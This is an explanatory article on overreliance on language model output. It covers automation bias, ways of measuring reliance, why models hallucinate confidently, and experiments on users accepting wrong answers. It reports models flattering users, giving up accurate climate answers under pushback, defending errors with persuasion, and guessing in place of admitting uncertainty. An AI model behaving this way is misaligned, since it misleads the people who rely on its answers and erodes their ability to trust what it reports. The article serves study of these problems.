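# Overreliance on Language Model Output: Confident Errors, Impersonation and Decisions Without Review

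## What does it mean to rely too much on a language model?

Overreliance on a large language model means accepting or acting on its output when that output is wrong. A large language model is the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It takes a request in ordinary language and writes an answer, and people use it to look up facts, draft documents, write code and get health or legal advice. Companies also connect models to other software, which may send an email or make a payment before anyone has read the model's text. Models are often right, but their wrong answers usually read the same as their right ones, and the harm depends largely on whether anyone checks an answer before it takes effect.

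### Fluent text and true text

*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. Developers train it on very large collections of text, mainly from the web, until it can estimate which word is likely to come next. To write an answer, the system picks a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Many products first search the web, add the results to the user's request, and have the model write from those documents.

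This procedure produces fluent sentences whether or not they are true. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1934" are equally fluent. Fluent writing by a person is a little evidence of knowledge, because someone who writes smoothly about kidney disease has usually studied it, but a model writes smoothly about nearly everything. Readers still judge a model's writing as they would a person's. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* that users mistake fluency and length for accuracy.

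A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or has no basis in its sources. Some authors prefer "confabulation", the term used in *Black Box Warning*, an article on using models in infectious-disease medicine. Whether a statement has a basis in the sources matters most in summaries. If a model credits a report with a finding that the report does not contain, that is a hallucination even if the finding is true. How often models hallucinate, and how confidently, depends partly on how developers train and score them.

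### Reliance and its two errors

Reliance is the observable act of using a system's output. It often doesn't match trust, which is an attitude towards the system. A clerk with a deadline may think poorly of a model but still rely on it by pasting its paragraph into the file. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that asking people how much they trust a system does not show whether they rely on it at the right moments.

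The opposite of overreliance is underreliance, which means rejecting output that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This requires the ability to tell good answers from bad ones, so using a model in moderation is not enough.

Suppose a model gives a user 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. The user accepts 76 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones.

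| | Model is right (80) | Model is wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts (91) | 76: appropriate reliance | 15: overreliance |
| User rejects (9) | 4: underreliance | 5: appropriate rejection |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong answers that the user accepted, which was 15 of 20, or 75%. The underreliance rate is the share of right answers that the user rejected, which was 4 of 80, or 5%. Of the 91 answers the user accepted, 76 were right, or 84%.

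That 84% is less impressive than it looks, because a user who accepted all 100 answers without reading them would still reach 80%. The figure also depends on the model. If the same user, with the same two error rates, had a model that was right 95 times in 100, the share would rise to about 96%, although the user would be no better at spotting a wrong answer.

Both error rates are needed to show whether a user can tell right answers from wrong ones, because a user can bring either rate to zero without any judgement, underreliance by accepting every answer and overreliance by rejecting every answer. This user did slightly better than chance. Someone who accepted 91 of the 100 answers at random would accept about 18 of the wrong ones, and this user accepted 15. Researchers do not always report both rates. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported an overreliance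 rate and only 8 an underreliance rate.

The same behaviour can give different rates of overreliance, depending on which questions are counted. The 75% counts every wrong answer that the user accepted, including answers to questions that the user would have got wrong alone. Other researchers follow a 2023 proposal by Schemmer and colleagues. They have people commit to an answer before seeing the model's, and then count the cases in which wrong advice displaced a right answer. Suppose the user in the example began with the right answer to 8 of the 20 questions that the model got wrong, and switched to the model's answer on 3 of them. The rate of overreliance is then 3 of 8, or about 38%. If the 3 are divided instead by all the questions on which the user began with the right answer, say 60 of the 100, the rate is 5%.

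Published rates of overreliance can look low. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, wrong advice misled teams in 1.7% of cases where they started with the right answer, and teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help. The 1.7% does not show that people catch nearly all of a model's errors. When the AI systems in the study agreed on a wrong answer, the rate rose above 10%.

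### Automation bias before language models

Psychologists and engineers first encountered overreliance on automation in cockpits and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called it "misuse" and distinguished it from two other errors. "Disuse" is neglecting or underusing automation, which they found was commonly due to false alarms. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the consequences for the people who still have to do part of it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

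Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's advice over other evidence. In 1999, the psychologist Linda Skitka, with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, published an experiment that measured it against a control group. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could fail and said that the gauges never would.

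Across 100 events, the aid failed to flag six that needed a response and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unflagged events (3%), while students with it missed 2.44 (41%). Researchers call it an omission error when people overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. Students with the aid also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%) even though accurate instruments were on the same screen.

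The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was right on the other 88 events. They estimated its reliability at about 82% when it was 94%, yet they followed most of its mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a similar mismatch between what pilots did and what they believed. In a simulator test, virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, then wrote on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

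Both kinds of error also occur in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In a study of ten British breast-screening readers, median sensitivity on cancers that the AI missed was 71% without its prompts and 39% with them.

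Neither study measured error rates in ordinary practice. The radiologists saw simulated advice that was wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, far more often than systems in clinical use, and the British study deliberately included many errors. The studies also don't show that such aids do more harm than good. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. As in the flight simulator, an aid can improve average performance while making people worse on the cases where it fails.

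### What language models change

In most of this research, a system offers one recommendation and a person accepts or rejects it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models differ from this setup in three ways.

People use models in conversation, so a suggestion in the second exchange may shape the question the user asks in the fifth, and there may be no single moment at which the user accepted anything. The output is also long and mixed in quality. If a model writes five sound paragraphs around one invented figure, and the user keeps four paragraphs and the figure, the result has no obvious cell in the table above. And because models are general-purpose, people ask them questions about careers or relationships that have no established correct answer.

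Ibrahim and colleagues propose to judge reliance partly by outcomes. On that view, a user overrelies if they use the model and do not get the result they wanted. This makes it possible to measure overreliance on advice, but the measure is affected by luck, because a person can follow good advice and fail or follow bad advice and succeed. The older definition is still clearer for factual questions, where someone can establish the right answer.

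Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent prose makes automation bias worse than a bare label or a warning light would, but found no study that tested this directly. More accurate models may not make the problem fade. They give users fewer wrong answers to accept, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the remaining errors are harder to detect because the surrounding output is more convincing.

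### Three situations

In the simplest case, a person accepts a false answer. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man gives the example of someone who asks a model about a suspicious email, reads that it looks safe, and clicks the link.

In other cases, software or an institution acts on output that nobody reviewed. The Centre's guidance defines overreliance as a failure of "people or systems", and it warns against letting a model's responses trigger payments, emails or changes to security settings without checks. An agent, which is a model set up to take actions over many steps, can do all of these. There may be no reader whose judgement failed, because the process lacks human review, in which a person who can change or stop an output examines it before it takes effect. Often someone chose to leave that step out, which is closer to what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse than to a lapse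 of attention.

People can also use generated content to deceive others by posing as someone with authority. They may use a voice clone (synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person), a deepfake video of an official saying something they never said, or a letter in a lawyer's style. Even simple material can be convincing. Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* cites a study in which 77% of participants mistook ChatGPT text for human writing. In such cases the model may have made no error, since it produced what its user asked for.

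In each situation, someone trusts what seems convincing without verifying it, which means checking a claim or an identity against a source independent of the one that supplied it. This is true of the person who clicks the link, the company whose software pays an invoice based only on a model's output, and the employee who obeys a familiar voice on the telephone. People can also rely too much on advice they believe comes from a human. Sánchez describes an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell to a similar extent under both labels.

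Only impersonation involves someone who intends to deceive. Risk classifications tend to separate the cases on this basis. The International AI Safety Report 2026 classes fabricated information as a malfunction and automation bias as a systemic risk, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. IISD's summary of the report lists criminal activity and manipulation under malicious use. The law firm Hogan Lovells likewise tells companies to treat AI-generated approval requests as a fraud risk, and staff who defer to wrong output as a separate risk.

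Model errors and fraud call for different remedies. A more accurate model gives honest users fewer false answers to accept, but it doesn't protect against fraudsters, who can use the same improvements to make more convincing forgeries. Fraudsters can also find out which checks a company makes and prepare for them.

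## Why do models state false things with confidence?

Models state false things with confidence mainly because developers train them to imitate text, which contains many facts too rare to learn, and then mostly grade them in ways that reward a guess over "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) sets out this account in full. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

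### Errors that come from imitating text

Pretraining, a language model's initial training on text, produces a base model. Some of the text is false, and models repeat some of the falsehoods. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would produce errors even if all of the text were true.

A model can avoid all error by always answering "I don't know" or by reciting its training documents, but it would then be a poor model of language. The proof therefore concerns models that fit the text well. It compares writing statements with the easier task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. In this task, half the statements are true ones drawn from the training text, and half are drawn at random from all the plausible falsehoods. A base model can do this because it gives every statement a probability. Statements with a probability above 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods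 count as valid, and the rest count as invalid.

Either kind of sorting mistake leads to false output. If a false statement lies above the cut-off, the model will sometimes write it. If true statements lie below the cut-off, the model has given them too little probability. A well-fitted model puts about as much total probability below the cut-off as real text does, and since the true statements there can absorb only a little of it, false ones get the rest. The result is a lower bound:

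error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (valid statements ÷ false statements) − δ

The fraction is small when there are many ways to be wrong. For a birthday it is 2/364, because the right date and "I don't know" are valid and 364 dates are not. The last term, δ, is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of real text that does. It should be close to zero after pretraining, since otherwise the developers could fit the text better just by scaling the probabilities up or down. A small δ is a weak form of calibration. The bound does not require calibration in the usual sense, where stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right.

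A model rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns that help it tell correct spellings from incorrect ones. No pattern helps it identify a birthday that never appeared in the training text, so its error rate in sorting right dates from wrong ones is near 50%, and the lower bound on its rate of false output approaches 100%.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will face such facts by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training text. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the items in a large sample turned up only once, about a fifth of the next items drawn will be ones that the sample missed. So if 20% of birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The exact theorem subtracts small corrections, which lower the minimum to about 18% with 100 million training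 examples and δ at zero. The theorem also shows that a calibrated model could have an error rate close to 20%, so the bound can't be raised much.

The theorem assumes that the right answers are random and independent, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask about facts in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a version without user questions or the option of saying "I don't know".

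The bound explains why models seldom get national capitals wrong, since the training text repeats them constantly. It explains invented references, such as those that have turned up in court filings, less well. Authors, journals and libraries all list the same publications, so few references should appear only once. In a revised version of the paper, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that these errors may occur because neural networks store such details less reliably than databases do. Some errors come from a poor model rather than missing facts. Over ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", partly because models process text in chunks instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, correctly finds one.

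### Tests that reward guessing

Developers could train a model to say "I don't know" about rare facts, but most tests discourage this. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing that a stranger's birthday is September 10 therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while saying "I don't know" has no chance. Abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the likely answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank an abstention below a helpful answer with factual errors. Because developers use test scores to choose between training methods and model versions, the scoring can shape a product even if nobody trains on the tests.

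OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns an average of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points, which is above zero only when p is greater than t.

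At t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a model has 60% confidence in its answer, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. Under ordinary grading (t = 0), the same guess has an expected score of 0.6.

| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score from answering when 60% sure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
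| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Examiners have long used penalties like these, including in earlier versions of the American SAT. The proposal would also state the penalty in the question itself, and would do so in the main tests that developers compete on instead of in separate hallucination tests.

Telling a model how its answers will be scored can greatly change how often it guesses. When Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA without stating a scoring rule, it abstained on 63.2% of questions, answered 16.0% correctly and got 20.8% wrong. When they told it that only right answers counted and that it should make its best guess, it abstained on just 1.5%. It then answered 21.8% correctly, slightly more than o4-mini, but got 76.7% wrong.

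The same authors tested whether scoring could discourage developers from using a remedy that works. They had four leading models of early 2026 answer each question twice and abstain if they judged their two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the remedy raised every model's score at every penalty for errors.

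However, stating a penalty did not make the models cautious enough. Without the remedy, all four scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by never answering. The authors also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they use a model. The experiment shows which methods a scoring rule would favour, but it does not show that new scoring rules would lead companies to release more careful models.

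### What later training changes

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it useful. In one common method, people pick the better of two answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. Kalai and colleagues note that this kind of training has reduced some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

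*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that training after pretraining also hurts calibration, even when accuracy improves. The paper reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. It also cites a finding that models trained for conversation are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies it.

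*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews two explanations. The first is that the models used in training to predict which answers people will prefer often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct, so the language model learns to sound sure. The second is that training towards the preferred answer may concentrate probability on that answer and leave less for others that could be right. Human raters may also prefer confident answers. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a conceptual essay, argues that people often choose a confident but slightly wrong answer over an accurate but heavily hedged one because the confident one seems more complete. This is weaker evidence than the measurements of calibration.

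Experiments on small models suggest that overconfidence depends on what training rewards. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods for a model with 4 billion parameters on seven tasks. Training it to imitate example answers left its confidence well calibrated, while training it on rewards or preferences made it overconfident. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), rewarding models only for correct answers made them the most overconfident. Rewards based on the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, produced well-calibrated models. The largest companies train far bigger models on mixtures of rewards that they do not fully disclose, so these results may not apply exactly to those models.

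### Agreement with the user

People also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and training on their preferences can teach a model to go along with a false premise. Researchers call this sycophancy. If a user asks why a treaty failed when it actually succeeded, a sycophantic model may explain the failure in detail, which looks to the user like independent confirmation that the treaty failed.

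In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after users complained that it praised any idea they offered, including harmful ones. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Губайловский, November 2026), an article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, reports that the company acknowledged relying too heavily on users' immediate approval and disapproval. The article mainly covers a Stanford study that ran 50 published tests of model behaviour on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had practically disappeared from newer models, and the newest almost never invented references, but sycophancy was one of three faults that had grown stronger.

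IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports on a study, backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which all 15 models eventually abandoned accurate answers about climate when users kept pushing back. The study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Researchers at the University of Arizona saw similar behaviour in seven models and point out that one-off exchanges may not reveal it. Most factual tests ask each question only once, so they may miss it.

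Some models defend a wrong answer when challenged. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which consultants tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they objected, the more the model tried to persuade them, sometimes with flattery. Arguing with a model is therefore a poor way to check its answers, since it may give up a right answer or stand by a wrong one.

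### Why search reduces errors but does not end them

Having a model write from search results helps most with rare facts, because the model does not need to have learned them. It does not change the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing useful, ordinary grading still gives more credit for guessing than for admitting that the search failed. Searching also does not help with miscalculations.

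The search may also turn up a bad source. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, which writes summaries above search results, presented as fact an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) uses the case to show that a system can cite a real page and still mislead. Sometimes the source is sound but the model misreports it. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) uses the term "misgrounding" for cases where a legal AI system cites a real case for a ruling that the case does not contain. A working link does not rule out this error, so the reader has to open the source and compare it with the claim.

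Sources also go out of date. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and that no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented old rules as current, or gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied across the UK. In a separate test of false claims circulating online, Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated misinformation even after the charity had published corrections.

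### Error rates in late 2026

A useful error rate has to count wrong answers separately from abstentions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, does this with difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It gives each model a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore subtracts 1 point, which is equivalent to a confidence target of 50%.

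Claude Fable 5.2, run at its maximum effort setting, had the highest net score (67) and accuracy (79%). It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and left about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. When it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than not.

Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort were far more cautious. Both had a hallucination rate of 4%, which Artificial Analysis defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct. The same calculation gives about 57% for Fable 5.2. But neither Gemini model reached the top three net scores, the lowest of which was 64, which implies that each left roughly a third or more of the questions without a full answer.

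Which model is better depends on how serious an error is. If the penalty for each wrong answer were 3 points instead of 1, Fable 5.2's score would fall from 67 to about 43, and with a 9-point penalty it would be well below zero. A low hallucination rate means little by itself, since a model can reach 0% by never answering. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the next-lowest rate, 8%. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models did not reliably hallucinate less, and that small models could match the calibration of leading ones.

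In earlier results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had 67% accuracy and a net score of 43, which implies that it answered about 24% of the questions wrong and left 9% unanswered. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the two sets of results may not be strictly comparable. Still, Fable 5.2 seems to have improved mainly by getting more questions right, and hardly at all by abstaining more. Neither set measures the error rate for everyday requests, which are usually easier.

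Safety refusals complicate the count, because a model may decline a biology question when a filter blocks the subject, whether or not it could have answered. The Fable results come from runs with a "fallback", in which another model answers questions that Fable refuses. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a graduate-level science test with a fallback, but 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures.

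### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Shao calls hallucinations "structurally inevitable" and expects them to last as long as models work by predicting the next piece of text. Kalai and colleagues argue instead that they are inevitable only for base models. A system with a database of questions and a calculator could answer what it has stored, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. This is consistent with their theorem, which applies to models that closely match their training text. A model that abstains on every unfamiliar birthday doesn't closely match that text, so δ, which measures the mismatch, is large and the theorem guarantees only a low minimum error rate, if any.

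*Innovation* (2026) points out another limit of the older theory, which is that Kalai and Vempala's framework has no notion of truth. It defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the kind of documents the model learned from. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. This means the proof that such models must hallucinate is partly a proof that they must produce new statements, which may be true.

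Hardly anyone would want to use the system in the database example, because people value models for writing about things that no one has listed in advance. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Abstaining at the right moments also requires a model to estimate its own accuracy well. The four models tested in early 2026 answered too often even though they had been told the penalty for an error.

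Some error is probably unavoidable in any model that answers a wide range of questions, but developers have a good deal of control over how much of it reaches users as a confident answer. Unavoidable error cannot explain why current models differ so much. Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models all learned from text by prediction, yet when they lack the right answer, Claude Fable 5.2 gives a wrong one in more than half of cases and the Gemini 4 models in 4%. In the experiments on small models, changing the reward was enough to change how overconfident they became. The Gemini results also suggest that a company can release a more cautious model before the popular tests change.

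Even with better incentives, models would make errors that users need to catch. A perfectly calibrated model that answered only when its confidence was above 75% would still give answers with 80% confidence, and one in five of those would be wrong.

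## Why do people accept wrong answers?

People accept wrong answers from a model mainly because they see no sign of an error and because checking takes time. Many also overestimate how often the model is right, or lose little themselves when it is wrong. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers decide in advance when an assistant will give a wrong answer.

### What people do when the model is wrong

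In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first of three experiments, 359 people each tried seven puzzles in a laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult GPT-4o in a window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

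People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the assistant solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles and followed 79.8% of the wrong answers it gave them. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting a model's answer with minimal scrutiny.

This is overreliance, but the 79.8% overstates the harm because many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, though it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If the whole drop came from puzzles on which they did open it, the assistant lowered their accuracy on those by about 27 points. The experiment also doesn't show how often models mislead people in ordinary use, because its assistant got half of these short puzzles wrong, far more than the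 models people use today would.

Liu and colleagues gave 77 people a GPT-4 assistant that supplied planted errors on three kinds of longer task, each with a 15-minute limit: ranking 15 items by their value for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a 700-word science article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The assistant gave a wrong ranking, 11 false details about the article and 20 false pieces of travel information, and defended these errors when questioned. For the article and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance by how many of the errors remained in the finished work. For the ranking, they compared each person's score with and without the assistant.

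The researchers also logged every click, scroll and paste. In the trip task, people who kept more of the errors typically pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left it unedited. People who kept fewer errors pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text. Those who relied less on the model also tended to read the task first, and several said they had formed their own idea before asking the model. One group paused for a long time, questioned the model, and then accepted its answer anyway, although this pattern came from only nine people.

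These are correlations, so copying may not be what causes people to miss errors. Someone who knows nothing about Copenhagen may both copy more and miss more errors. The researchers also told participants to use the model and set the time limit so that they would need it, so the study provides little evidence about how much people rely on a model when using it is optional.

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Awareness of AI mistakes was high, and many respondents said that they check for them. Records of real conversations show less checking, at least within the chat. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analyses 489,283 exchanges with ChatGPT and other assistants. In 368,644 of them, the user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked.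 Users asked the assistant to support its answer or disputed it in 28.7% of these cases, and carried on in the rest.

The remaining 71.3% is not a rate of overreliance, because Biswas and Lin did not measure whether the answers were right, and some users may have checked them elsewhere. A user who asks the model "Are you sure?" also doesn't get independent evidence. Rates of questioning varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned about 71% of the answers or more.

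In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tracked whether people checked a chatbot's answers outside the chat. Their 199 participants installed a browser extension that recorded which pages they opened, then answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, right three times and wrong three times, along with a button that opened a web search. Of the participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 did so for none.

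People were not measurably more likely to check a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Visiting more websites didn't predict getting the question right, but the researchers had taken the wrong options from misleading search results, which made the questions hard to answer by searching. People who consulted other AI tools did better overall, but they did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual. The kind of person who seeks a second opinion may therefore do better anyway.

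### Fluency and tone

Shaw and Nave suggest that people treat fluent, confident answers as authoritative and so examine them less. This is plausible, but their experiments did not vary how fluent or confident the assistant was.

Yazan and colleagues gave half of their participants a neutral chatbot and the other half a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The paper reports that warmth increased agreement when the chatbot was wrong, with the odds of agreeing estimated at about twice those for the neutral version. The estimate for right answers was nearly the same, about 1.9 times, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. The results therefore give little reason to think that warmth matters more when a chatbot is wrong. The effect for right and wrong answers combined was also not statistically significant. Warmth may make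 people somewhat more likely to agree with a chatbot in general, but a larger experiment would have to confirm this.

Models can also sound well sourced without giving a source. Biswas and Lin found language that invoked research, experts or official reports in 31.9% of the answers they studied (about 21% after correcting for false matches), and a web address in 1.33%. Users questioned answers containing such language slightly more often than other answers, although a reader could easily take it as a sign that someone has already checked the claim. They also questioned answers that expressed uncertainty slightly more often. The features of an answer predicted the user's reaction only a little better than chance. The subject of the conversation and how far it had progressed were slightly better predictors.

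Model-written text can also change decisions that have no right or wrong answer. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes an experiment by Abeer Alessa and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego. Seventy people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of reviews. Participants said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time after reading positive summaries, compared with 52.3% after reading the original reviews.

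This shows influence but not overreliance, because the researchers asked about intentions to buy everyday products, and a buyer may have been right to want the product. A summary may persuade people simply because it is shorter and clearer. Distortion by the models is a less obvious explanation. The team's paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), reports that most of the models tested changed the framing in roughly 15% of summaries. For product reviews, however, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which should make a product less attractive.

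### Knowledge and past experience

People often consult a model because they do not know the answer, so its errors are hard for them to recognise. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who scored higher on a short reasoning test were much less likely to follow a wrong answer, while those who trusted AI more were much more likely to do so.

In the study by Yazan and colleagues, participants who said they were familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answer about it. Participants who understood chatbots better were more likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, although they did not check more often. They may have been better at judging what they found.

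A good past record gives people a reason to trust a model, and much of that trust is deserved. In the same study, people who used chatbots more frequently also trusted them more, and one wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". But users only know about the errors they notice, so a model that gets five of 100 answers wrong looks 99% accurate to a user who spots one of them.

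Shaw and Nave's results show that people learn little from errors that nobody points out. Participants with the assistant averaged 77.0% confidence in their answers, compared with 65.3% for those working alone, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the assistant happened to give them more wrong answers.

In the third experiment, which had 450 online participants, half learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They also earned 20 cents for each right answer and were entered in a $20 lottery. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without feedback or payment. The design does not separate the effect of feedback from that of money. Even with feedback and payment, participants solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the assistant was wrong, compared with 64.2% without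 the assistant.

None of these experiments gave people a long run of right answers from a language model followed by a wrong one. The claim that a good record causes overreliance on models therefore rests on the link between use and trust, and on older studies of automation.

### Time pressure and errors nobody notices

Shaw and Nave found that a time limit barely changed how often people followed an assistant's wrong answers. They gave about half of their 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. People who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. On puzzles without the assistant, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%.

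The time limit mainly hurt people who rejected a wrong answer and then had to find the right one. When people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and solved the puzzle in 19.7% of cases across the three experiments, but in 6.2% under time pressure. Some of this drop may be due to people running out of time, since the researchers counted a missed deadline as a wrong answer.

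An employee facing a deadline can often skip the check without anyone noticing. Le and Kunz, in *When humans stop thinking* (2026), studied this in six experiments with 1,370 participants, including 160 service employees. They use the term "AI complacency" for intentionally neglecting to validate a model's output. Participants who were less accountable for monitoring the output were more complacent, and this led them to confirm false information. Complex tasks and heavy workloads made the effect stronger. Complacency was less likely to lead to errors when people were accountable for the results of their work.

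Axios summarised the main cause as no one paying attention to the errors. The paper's explanation is slightly different and concerns whether employees are accountable for checking. Many people at a company could therefore see a document without anyone being responsible for verifying it. Some of the outcomes, such as willingness to oversee the output, are attitudes, which are weaker evidence than the decisions to confirm false information.

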